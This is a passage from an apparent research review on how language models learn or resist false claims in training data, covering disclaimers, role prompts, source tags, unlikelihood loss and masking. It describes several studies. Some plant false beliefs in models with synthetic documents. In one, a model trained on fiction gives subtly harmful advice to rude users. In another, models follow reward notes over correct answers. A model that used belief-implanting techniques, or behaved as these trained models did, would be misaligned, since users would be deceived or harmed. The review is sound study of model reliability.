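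It is less clear why disclaimers weakened only egregious claims. Perhaps a model that has already learned how gravity works can use the disclaimer to explain why a text contradicts what it learned. Or egregious beliefs may be so fragile that almost any interference weakens them. Either way, disclaimers had the least effect on claims that conflicted with little of what the model had already learned.

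Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation, on most tests, in how firmly it later held the claim. A famous myth that the model has seen refuted many times should therefore be hard to implant, and labeling it as false may keep the model from believing it. The model is more likely to believe a recent rumor or an obscure technical error despite the label.

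These experiments also test labels under harsh conditions. The short disclaimer is 16 words at the top of a document of several hundred, everything after it supports the claim, and the model sees 40,000 such documents. Fact-checkers usually state the claim briefly and spend most of the article on the evidence against it, so ordinary training on fact-checks would also reward the model for producing the refutation. The disclaimer results are therefore better evidence about the effect of a developer adding a warning to the top of otherwise unchanged misinformation than about the effect of training on fact-checks.

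### Why pretending was different

Only the bottom row of the table shows no remaining belief in any of the four grades. In this case, the training chats began with a system prompt, which is text that precedes the conversation. The prompt contained the whole false story, labeled it false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true when talking to the user. The assistant's replies then supported the claim as usual. When the team tested the model without the system prompt, the model answered as if it had never learned the claim.

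Placing the same instruction at the top of documents prevented belief in egregious falsehoods but didn't eliminate belief in more plausible ones. It also substantially weakened belief on a test in which the model read both versions of the story and chose the more likely one.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction put the model into a role, so the training updates changed the part of the model that plays roles and not the part it uses for truthful answers. A disclaimer would not have this effect, because it describes the text without giving the model a role to play. Models may also adopt a role more easily in a chat, where there is an assistant to play, than in a document.

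A simpler explanation is that the model may have answered truthfully after training because it had learned almost nothing. The system prompt contained the false story, and in another experiment the team showed that an untrained model told to pretend already gives the false answers to direct questions. If the target replies were already likely, the loss on them would have been low, and training would have changed the model little. The longer disclaimer counts somewhat against this explanation, since it also summarized the false story and the model still absorbed the claim. But that disclaimer stood at the top of documents containing many details that a summary would leave out, so the model may still have had more to learn from them.

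Which tokens count toward the loss can matter too. In a comparison using chats without labels, Slocum and colleagues found that training on both sides of the conversation planted a claim as effectively as training on documents, while masking the user's turn weakened the belief. This is mildly encouraging for correction pairs, which also mask the user's turn. However, the assistant in these chats still asserted the false claim, and the model still learned it despite the masking.

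A better test of the role-play explanation would leave some details of the false story out of the system prompt and include them only in the assistant's replies. After training, researchers could ask about those details with and without the instruction to pretend. If the model learned the story as part of a role, it should give the details only when told to pretend. If it gives them in neither case, it learned too little to test the explanation. Another set of chats could present the same story as true in the system prompt, which would separate the effect of pretending from the effect of having the story in the prompt.

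### Evidence about roles

Nobody appears to have published exactly that test, but several experiments from 2026 bear on whether what a model learns in a role can be confined to that role. In the closest one, *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or agreeing with users' wrong answers, under one of 15 system prompts. They measured how much more often each of the 120 resulting models showed the behavior under its training prompt than under others.

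Before training, Zhao and colleagues had measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state as a default assistant. The further a prompt moved them, the more the behavior stayed confined to that prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. To test whether distance was a cause, they first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt. When they then taught it to agree with wrong answers under the playful prompt, the gap between that prompt and the others was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26 without the extra step.

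If the same holds for factual claims, an instruction to pretend should protect a model more the further it moves the model from its default character. A short disclaimer may hardly move it. But Zhao and colleagues studied behavioral habits, and a model may store facts differently.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied factual claims. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers in the voice of each of 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They then had the model assert something the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and replied that many experts disagree. The model defended outdated claims 14.2% of the time and true ones 64.9% of the time. It often backed down while still speaking as the character.

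That fits the idea that a model can play a role without adopting its beliefs. But the tests kept the character's system prompt in place, so they don't show what remained once the role ended. The training was also tiny compared with training on 40,000 documents. After more intensive character training, the same model defended the outdated claims 62% of the time, so a role doesn't always keep false beliefs shallow.

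Presenting text as fiction is even less reliable at keeping a model from adopting the behavior in it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character began to give subtly harmful advice after another character insulted them. The training examples made clear that the text was fiction, with a user asking for a story and the assistant writing it. In later conversations about other subjects, the model gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user became rude and never when the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so 0.9% of the time with rude users.

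In further experiments, the assistant picked up habits mainly from characters who resembled it, for example more from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' findings about distance from the default character. It also suggests that labeling a text as fiction may have little effect if the text sounds like something the assistant would write, such as a calm, informative article that is false.

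### Reading a warning and training on one

In the disclaimer experiments, the model understands a warning in its prompt but largely fails to learn from one in its training data. Similar gaps appear in tasks that don't involve falsehoods. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Models often generalized more flexibly from the prompt, while fine-tuned models could fail at simple deductions from what they had learned. Inferring that a document's claims are false because the document is labeled false is a deduction of this kind.

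Their remedy was to have the model draw inferences from the material while it was in the prompt, then add those inferences to the training data. For warnings, this would mean training the model on the label's implications as well as on the labeled document. The chain rule also supports this, since only a text without the warning can reward the model for rejecting the claim when no warning is present.

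In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested two methods that do something like this, along with plain labels, on Qwen3-8B. Two long training runs used about 10,000 documents each. One set claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics, and the other described an invented dentist in Portland. Another 74 short runs covered invented novelists and other made-up subjects. The labeled documents began and ended with strongly worded notices. The table gives the share of later answers that treated the planted content as false.

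| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Labeled documents | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Labeled answers distilled into the model | 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Edited training updates | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The labels made almost no difference. For the dentist, the result was worse with labels than without, although the unlabeled figure varied a lot between runs. The invented subjects resemble the plausible facts in the Llama experiments, because the model knew nothing that contradicted them. The result for the Sheeran claim is more surprising, because the claim is implausible enough that a disclaimer might have helped, as it did with egregious facts in the larger Llama model. The two teams used different models and scoring methods, so it is unclear why their results differ.

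The model's TruthfulQA score also fell, from 70% to 63% after training on the labeled Sheeran documents and to 67% after training on the unlabeled ones. This was one run on one claim, so it can't establish that labeled falsehoods reduce truthfulness in general.

The distillation method uses the model's ability to understand a warning in its prompt. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions about the claim after reading a prompt that explains it is fictional. The model being trained sees the documents and the questions without that explanation. Its loss combines the usual loss for predicting the documents with a penalty for answering differently from the teacher. The model therefore learns the documents' contents and, separately, how to discuss them without a warning.

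This worked very well, but it requires new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Penman designed the other method, which gives the paper its title, to avoid that requirement. A small added network changes the training updates as the model learns from a document. Penman trained this network on about 4,000 other subjects, rewarding it when the updated model answered as the teacher would. The finished network could then be used with documents on new subjects, without labels or teacher answers. Training the network for a single 8-billion-parameter model took about 190 hours of processor time, and the network had no effect when later training used a lower learning rate than the one used while training it.

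Both methods provide good evidence that a model can learn the contents of a false document without internalizing them. But both require someone to know which documents are false. The added network makes the model treat whatever it processes as fiction, and in the long runs Penman switched it on only for the planted documents, not for the ordinary text mixed in with them.

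## Learning which sources and labels to trust

Penman had to build and train an extra network to change how a model learns from false documents. Ordinary training might produce a similar change by itself if the model could learn from the data that a label predicts which texts are reliable. The disclaimer experiments gave models little opportunity to learn this, because almost nothing else in the fine-tuning data contradicted the labeled claims.

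In implicit meta-learning, ordinary training changes how strongly a model learns from later texts that carry a given mark. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) report what they consider the first clear demonstration of it in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They first published the experiment in 2023.

### An experiment with random tags

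The team fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions about 4,000 famous people, and replaced most of the people's names with random aliases such as "xyz". Separate texts, called definitions, linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with a tag, a random string of six characters that meant nothing to the model before training. In the table, the made-up tag "qwerty" stands for a reliable source and "plmokn" for an unreliable one.

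| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, definition | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | plmokn abc Socrates |
| Stage 1, question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | Where did abc live? UK |
| Stage 2, definition | qwerty bgn Darwin | plmokn qwe Curie |
| Test after stage 2 | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

In stage 1, the model trained on definitions and question-answer pairs. For 1,000 people, the definition had the reliable tag and the answers fit the person it named. For another 1,000, the definition had the unreliable tag and the answers did not fit. If a definition with the reliable tag links "xyz" to Cleopatra, learning that link helps the model predict the answers about "xyz". If a definition with the unreliable tag links "abc" to Socrates, learning that link makes its predictions worse. The model therefore lowers its loss by using definitions with the reliable tag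 and ignoring those with the unreliable tag.

Stage 2 contained only new definitions, with new aliases and new people. Because the data had no questions, the model could not lower its loss by treating the two tags differently, and the training loss was almost the same for both. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fit the person in the definition, whichever tag the definition had. A lower score for definitions with the unreliable tag would mean the model had internalized them less.

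Over 20 runs, each with new random tags and aliases, the models answered questions more accurately when the alias had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the question asked directly for the name behind an alias. Since the tags were random strings, the difference must come from stage 1.

In Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, and weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle. It therefore doesn't seem to depend on language or pretraining.

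### How far the effect goes

The models did not learn to ignore definitions with the unreliable tag. After stage 1, they did slightly worse on held-out questions about aliases with a wrong definition than on questions about aliases with no definition. They had partly absorbed the wrong definitions even though this hurt their predictions, perhaps because the alias and the name had appeared side by side.

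On questions asking for a name, the models did better with a tag they first saw in stage 2 than with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and when they merged the two stages, the models did better with the reliable tag. Perhaps stage 1 made the models learn less from text with either familiar tag, and least from text with the unreliable one.

Word order also mattered. On the name questions, the effect appeared only when the name came last in the definition. Part of the reason is the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A definition that puts "Cleopatra" before "xyz" therefore does little to help a model answer a question about "xyz". But even when the alias came before the name, the effect disappeared on these questions if the tag came after both. On other questions, putting the tag last only weakened the effect.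 If this holds for ordinary text, a notice at the end of an article would have less effect than one at the beginning.

The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted which definitions were correct. A tag that was right half the time had no effect. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the models internalized wrong definitions with that tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong definitions. A model could therefore absorb an occasional falsehood from a source that is usually right.

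In this experiment, "reliable" also means only that a definition agrees with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to trust a large set of conspiracy theories in the same way if they are consistent with each other.

In a footnote, they report a test closer to training on labeled falsehoods. They skipped stage 1 and trained a model on the new definitions alone, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model answered questions about names better after "is" statements than after "is not" statements, but not questions about attributes, such as the country where a person lived. For attributes, it either drew on "qwe is not Curie" about as much as on "qwe is Curie" or had learned too little from both to answer. Either way, the wording had only a partial effect, even though the model knew its meaning from pretraining.

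A natural next experiment would be to train a model first on claims with a plain-language warning, together with other texts that contradict those claims, and then on new claims with the same warning but no contradicting texts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets, and they name realistic training data as an important next step.

### Two possible explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. The gradient-alignment hypothesis concerns what happens during training. For any text, the gradient records how the loss would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. Let g_D be the gradient for a definition and g_Q the gradient for a related question and its answer. One small training step on the definition, with learning rate η, then changes the loss on the question by approximately

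−η (g_D · g_Q)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are perpendicular, the model can learn to reproduce the definition without changing its answers, which is a fairly exact description of learning a text without internalizing it. According to the hypothesis, stage 1 moves the weights to a point where the gradients align well for definitions with the reliable tag and less well for the others.

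The team measured the gradients before the models had trained on any stage 2 definitions. Alignment was indeed higher for the reliable tag on two measures based on the product above, but not on the squared distance between the gradients. The researchers attributed this exception to the reliable definitions having larger gradients.

Earlier theoretical work suggests that ordinary training produces such alignment because small batches favor weights at which the gradients of different batches agree. This tendency should weaken as batches grow, and implicit meta-learning did fade with larger batches, practically vanishing when every step used the whole dataset. However, the models also became worse at answering all the questions, so the weaker effect may have had another cause.

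Under the selective-retrieval hypothesis, the model might store definitions slightly differently depending on which of the two tags they have. In stage 1, it might learn to answer by looking up only those stored the way reliable definitions are. It would then store new definitions in the same places as earlier ones with the same tag.

To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations while it processed a question about an alias. With the standard word order, the probes could not identify which tag the alias's definition had carried, or even whether the alias had a definition. They succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The model favored the reliable tag with both word orders, so it probably doesn't work by recalling the tag and then using it to determine whether to apply the definition. The researchers still think it plausible that the model retrieves only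 reliable definitions and gets random noise for other aliases, but if so, it is unclear why the probes could not detect the difference.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result at a higher level, as inference to the best explanation. The answers in the training data make most sense if one source is reliable, and the model behaves as if it had drawn that conclusion. The paper credits Berglund and colleagues with a similar finding from 2023. This description is helpful, but it doesn't explain how training produces the behavior.

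### Real institutions and invented ones

If pretraining already taught models which sources to trust, a false claim should be easier to train into them when a famous university appears to endorse it. In response to the work on implicit meta-learning, Slocum and colleagues tested this by having a language model revise their synthetic documents in four ways.

| Revision | Effect on belief in the false claim |
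|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | None |
| Believable but fictional people and institutions | None |
| No affiliations or other signs of credibility | None |
| Everyday language in place of technical terms | Somewhat weaker on some tests |

Everyday language had its clearest effect on a test that gave the model highly technical descriptions of the true and false versions of the world. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

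In a related comparison, the team started with documents that contradicted the false story in places, supported it only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". The model's belief in the story rose substantially when the team removed the contradictions or made the support more direct. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

These results are consistent with the random-tag experiment. In that experiment, a tag in a fixed position perfectly predicted whether a definition would be useful, across 2,000 people. In the synthetic documents, nothing rewarded the model for distinguishing between sources, so any preference would have had to come from pretraining, where models may learn to group texts by the kind of author behind them. The corpus of 40,000 documents was also larger than the model needed to learn most claims, so a small preference could easily have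 gone unnoticed. Even so, if pretraining taught models to learn much more from reputable sources, removing every sign of reputation should have made some difference.

### Tags throughout pretraining

Developers could help a model learn about sources by tagging every document from the start of pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested a simple version on synthetic biographies. One eighth of the training text described a set of "useful" people, whose biographies the models saw at least 100 times. The rest was "junk", drawn from the biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The researchers compared how much knowledge about the useful people a model could store per parameter with how much it could store after 100 exposures without junk.

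| Training data | Exposures to useful facts | Reduction in stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Junk, no tag | 100 | Up to 20-fold |
| Junk, no tag | 300 | 3-fold |
| Junk, no tag | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Junk, tag on useful texts | 100 | 2-fold |
| Junk, tag on useful texts | 300 | None |

The tag was a single token at the start of each useful text, similar to "wikipedia.org". Nobody told the models what it meant, so they must have learned from the data that texts with the tag were worth remembering. Marking the junk instead also worked, but Allen-Zhu and Li consider this less practical because junk on the web comes from so many sites.

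The junk facts were rare rather than false, and they did not contradict the useful ones. The tag therefore helped the models store recurring facts, not reject false ones. Even without a tag, junk made up of a few facts repeated very often did not harm the models' useful knowledge. Popular myths also recur, so a model that uses repetition to rate sources could treat a site full of familiar myths as a good one.

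Tags also help on real web pages, though less. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web text, placing information about each page before its text and masking that information from the loss. A model given each page's full URL needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores of a standard model trained on 100 billion. A finely graded quality score worked about as well, but the same score rounded to three levels had no noticeable benefit.

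This is discouraging for a label with only two values, true and false. But the score measured how educational a page was, and the corpus had already excluded low-scoring pages, so the three levels separated good pages from slightly better ones. A label that separates truth from falsehood might carry more information. The benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning, and none was designed to measure whether models repeat misconceptions.

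Developers already use such tags in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose pretraining texts begin with their content type, language, domain and source. Its developers first trained the model to predict these tags too, then later masked them from the loss. Their stated aim was faster and more efficient learning, not truthfulness.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used tags to let a model learn from bad text without imitating it, which is closer to the purpose of labeled falsehoods. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training data, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. When they used the trained model, they always started it with the "good" token. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tested them for offensive language, leaked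 personal information and badly formatted code.

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, text from a normally trained model averaged 0.0141, and text from the model with tokens averaged 0.0011. Filtering out the bad text gave a better score only for code formatting. On other tasks, the models with tokens stayed close to normally trained ones. They kept their advantage when the researchers searched for prompts that would provoke bad output.

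This method may have worked better than the disclaimers in the previous section because it had two advantages that a disclaimer at the top of a long article lacks. Both tokens appeared throughout the corpus, on all kinds of subjects, so using them improved the model's predictions everywhere. The labels also came directly before each sentence or line, which worked substantially better than one label per document.

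Korbak and colleagues mention falsehoods among the problems with web text but do not include them in their experiments. Doing so would require an automatic scorer for truth, and falsehoods are as hard to label automatically as they are to filter. A model might also confine a rude style to the "bad" token while a false fact from the same sentence still influences its other answers.

### When a model relies on the label

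A model can also learn to follow a reliable label instead of learning the skill the label was supposed to teach. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on commonsense multiple-choice questions. Every correct option carried the note "(Reward: 5)" and every wrong one "(Reward: 0)", and the target answer was always correct. When the researchers moved the high reward to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained on the same questions without notes chose it 12% to 16% of the time.

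The wording of the note hardly mattered during training, since a nonsense word such as "Florp" produced the same dependence. Telling two of the models to ignore the notes did not help. In the two models tested, Qwen and Llama, an explicit "(Correct answer)" beside the right option usually overrode a misplaced reward.

Without any notes, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the common-sense questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The damage was easier to see on mathematics questions, where models whose training notes had always been right scored 32% to 41% without notes, compared with 81% to 87% for models whose notes had been right only half the time. The models trained on always-correct notes seem to have learned to read the notes and either learned less mathematics or lost some of what they knew.

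The equivalent for labeled falsehoods would be a model that rejects claims that carry a warning but is no better than before at identifying false claims without one. Developers face a dilemma because implicit meta-learning grew stronger as tags became more reliable, but in Jia and Wu's experiments, models also became more dependent on notes as the notes became more reliable. On a set of science questions, Qwen followed a misplaced note 5% of the time if its training notes had been right half the time, and 95% of the time if they had always been right.

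Leaving the label off some texts might help. Fan and colleagues dropped the tags from 10% of their documents. They also describe an earlier method, MeCo, which removes the tags in the last phase of pretraining so that the model can work without them. Neither step tested whether models can spot unlabeled falsehoods.

### Sources named in a prompt

Deployed models are also given sources in their prompts, for example when they search the web. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how well 13 models take a source's reliability into account. They asked a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a certain news site gave a figure, which was usually wrong, and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in reliability, which was measured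 by combining professional ratings.

Models in the study gave reliable sites little extra weight. The correlation between a site's reliability and how much models changed their answers after seeing information from it was only about 0.03 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with a site's popularity was 0.07. Larger and newer models were better at moving toward the truth but no better at distinguishing between sources. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

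The models could judge the sites' reliability better than their answers reflected. When prompted to rate each site's reliability before answering again, they gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with the professional ones. The size of their changes then correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but still at only 0.09 with the professional ratings.

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) also found that models contain information about the reputations of news outlets. They showed vision-language models, which process images and text, screenshots of identical articles under eight different mastheads and asked whether the source was credible. In the model they studied most closely, the answers ranked the outlets much as a professional rating service does (correlation 0.88). A respected masthead could also lead a model to call a story credible despite obvious warning signs. Models seem to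 draw on this information when asked directly about credibility, but often not when asked about something else.

Even sources that the prompt describes as worthless can sway small models. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". A professor's hint had the strongest effect, but a dog's had about the same effect as a friend's.

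For two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, the researchers also stated how often the source was right. Each question had four options, so a source that is right 25% of the time is only guessing. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule says that its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model chooses an answer and the probability that it doesn't. The formula gives 0 for a source that guesses and a negative number for a worse one, because a suggestion from a source that is usually wrong is evidence against the suggested answer. Yet both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt said that the source was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the log-odds by 5.89, but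 it increased them by 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about 0.44, enough to turn a 50% chance of choosing it into 61%. The models failed to infer that a hint meant to mislead them was probably wrong, though they could follow direct negation. When a professor said that the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

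Using a source well in a prompt is a different ability from learning selectively during training. In a prompt, the model can see both the source and the claim, and its weights stay fixed. In training, the source has to affect how a text changes the weights, and the model must later answer without seeing the source again. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) makes a similar distinction about its own prompt experiments, which measured how models respond to descriptions of sources, not whether they learn from experience which sources are reliable.

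The two abilities might still be related. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark on which recent models did poorly, suggests that capable models pretrained with source tags could learn to judge documents better. But improving one ability doesn't necessarily improve the other. Ashkinaze and colleagues made models more discerning just by asking them to rate the source first. Recognizing a disclaimer did not protect the models that Slocum and colleagues trained.

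## Making false tokens less likely, or not training on them

Instead of adding warnings or source tags to the text around a falsehood, developers can change the training loss on the false words. They can penalize the model for predicting those words or exclude them from the loss.

### The unlikelihood loss

Ordinary training lowers −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the text. Unlikelihood training uses a different loss for each token that the model should avoid:

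−ln(1 − p)

If the model gives "arthritis" a probability of 0.9 after "Cracking your knuckles causes", this loss is 2.30. The loss falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, so lowering it makes the unwanted token less likely.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced this loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models from repeating themselves. Their standard model, trained on Wikipedia articles, often repeated phrases such as "Spanish, Italian" over and over. At each position, they penalized the words that had already appeared in the passage, except for the actual next word, which kept the ordinary loss. Then they briefly fine-tuned the model on its own continuations, with a penalty on repeated phrases. The share of repeated four-word sequences in its output fell from 44% to 6%, compared with less than 1% in human text.

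A program can find repeated words by searching the passage, but finding false words requires a person who knows the facts or a classifier that can detect false claims. Someone must also decide which tokens to penalize. In the knuckle sentence, the first four words are harmless, and penalizing them would make the model less likely to mention knuckle cracking at all.

### What one training step changes

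A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If token i has the score a_i, its probability p_i is e^(a_i) divided by the sum of e^(a_j) over all tokens j.

Let f be the penalized token. The unlikelihood loss changes with p_f at the rate 1 / (1 − p_f). In turn, p_f changes with its own score at the rate p_f (1 − p_f), and with the score of another token j at the rate −p_f p_j. Multiplying these rates gives the gradient:

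- for the score of f: p_f
- for the score of any other token j: −p_f p_j / (1 − p_f)

Training moves each score opposite to its gradient, so the penalized token's score goes down and every other token's score goes up in proportion to that other token's current probability. The formula doesn't depend on which of the other tokens are true.

Suppose a question has three possible answers. The true one has a probability of 0.30, the penalized false one 0.50, and a second false one 0.20. A step of size 1 on the scores raises the true answer's score by 0.3, lowers the penalized answer's by 0.5 and raises the second false answer's by 0.2. The table gives the new probabilities and the results of two other losses from the same starting point.

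| Loss | True answer | Penalized false answer | Second false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Unlikelihood on the false answer | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary loss on the true answer | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

With the penalty alone, nearly a third of the probability that the first falsehood loses goes to the second falsehood. The true answer does well here only because it started out more likely than the second falsehood. If the true answer and the first falsehood each start at 0.10 and the second falsehood at 0.80, the same step lowers the true answer to 0.095 and raises the second falsehood to 0.82.

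Adding the ordinary loss on the true answer, as Welleck and colleagues did with the next word, usually prevents this. In the second example, the penalty would need almost 30 times the weight of the ordinary loss to start lowering the true answer's probability. In *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023), Yang, Lin and colleagues report a related concern from earlier work, that a heavy penalty might lower the correct token's probability late in training. They used the penalty to stop chatbots from copying reference passages, and weakened it as the unwanted token became less likely.

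In the table's example, the ordinary loss on the true answer also helps more than the penalty, and it makes both falsehoods less likely. A penalty is therefore most useful when added to training on true answers, or when developers know an answer is false but don't know the right one. Preference training also supplies a better answer alongside the worse one. In a real model, training changes the weights that produce the scores rather than the scores directly, so a step can also affect the answers to other questions.

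*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) describes a cruder method called gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the wrong answer. It lowers the wrong answer's score in proportion to 1 − p_f, so it lowers the score most when the answer is already unlikely. In the paper's experiments, the method greatly reduced wrong answers to the questions used in training. The researchers doubted that it would help with other questions, because unlearning a wrong answer to one question seems unlikely to affect the answer to another.

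Unlikelihood training pushes down a false token in proportion to its probability, p_f, so the push is strongest for falsehoods the model states confidently and weakens as they become less likely. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) proposes using it on these confident falsehoods but leaves the experiment to future work.

### Contradictions and negated facts

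Some researchers have used the unlikelihood loss on problems more closely related to truth than repetition is. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) tried to stop chatbots from contradicting what they or their assigned personas had already said. They used a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They applied the ordinary loss to the compatible replies and the unlikelihood loss to every token of about 110,000 contradictory replies.

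Li and colleagues tested the model by comparing the perplexity of two possible replies to a sentence. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower value means that the text is more predictable to the model. Before this training, a neutral reply had lower perplexity than a contradictory one only 18% of the time. They believe this was because contradictions often reuse most of the words of the sentence they contradict. After training, the neutral reply had lower perplexity 78% of the time. In full conversations, the figure rose from 37% to 70%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue barely changed, rising from 11.4 to 11.9.

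One of their examples shows that the penalty can depend on context. When a speaker had said "I do not like running though", training raised the perplexity of the reply "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9. When the speaker had said "I do like running though", training lowered the perplexity of the same reply from 26.2 to 3.1. This context dependence is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to reject a claim and still be able to discuss it.

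Some of the improvement could come from training on the compatible replies, because the original model had not trained on this dataset. The test measured only which of two given replies the model assigned a higher probability, not what it would write. The model also only had to detect a conflict with the preceding text, whereas recognizing a falsehood usually means detecting a conflict with something learned in training.

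In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. BERT often gave the same answer to a factual prompt with and without a "not". For example, it completed both "The capital of Cuba is" and "The capital of Cuba is not" with "Havana".

The team took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them automatically and penalized a key word in the negated version. They always put the original sentence first as a reference, because a negated sentence is not false in itself. For example, after "Humans have a rational soul", they penalized the word "soul" in "Humans do not have a rational soul". They also trained the model to keep its old predictions on sentences without a negation. The table gives averages over the four sets of facts they used for testing. An error means the model's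 top prediction made the negated statement false.

| Model and training | Errors on negated facts | Correct on original facts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, before training | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| BERT-base, keeping old predictions only | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| BERT-base, penalty without the reference | 8.1% | 17.3% |
| BERT-base, penalty with the reference | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| BERT-large, before training | 9.2% | 19.4% |
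| BERT-large, same training as BERT-base | 9.5% | 19.1% |
| BERT-large, ten times the learning rate | 7.7% | 15.7% |

The second row is a control, and it shows that the rest of the training explains only about a point of the improvement. With the reference sentence, the penalty more than halved the errors without harming the model's knowledge. After training, BERT-base still completed "iOS is developed by" with "Apple", but its first choice for "iOS is not developed by" was now "Microsoft".

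Without the reference, the penalty gave no improvement over the control, probably because the penalized words came from arbitrary sentences that the model couldn't check. This suggests that a model learns more from a penalty on a false word when the text also contains the fact that makes it false, as in a fact-check, than when the text only lists myths.

The same training didn't help BERT-large, and a higher learning rate reduced errors only by damaging the model's knowledge. Hosseini and colleagues had to use smaller batches for this model and recommend more tuning, so the failure may not be due to its size. The test is also lenient, since any answer other than the true fact counts as a success, including "vain", the trained model's top prediction for "Charles Nodier did not die in".

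### Leaving words out of the loss

With loss masking, the model reads the masked words, but they add nothing to the loss. Developers routinely do this when they train models to use tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends giving search results and other tool outputs a loss weight of zero, because the model didn't write them.

Suppose a document says, "Some people say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but studies have found no link." If a developer masks the false claim, the model isn't trained to write it, but still learns to write "but studies have found no link" after reading it. The model would learn the same thing from a correction pair, but masking lets the developer use existing documents without turning them into questions and answers.

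Masking a false claim helps less if the text after it assumes the claim is true. If the sentence continued with "so pianists should avoid it", training would still reward the model for treating the masked claim as true. In one training example from Sutradhar and Roger, the masked tag stated that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared, and the document after it was titled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot". Some models trained on such documents accepted the facts even without the tag. A developer would have to mask everything that assumes the claim, which in a long article could be nearly the whole text.

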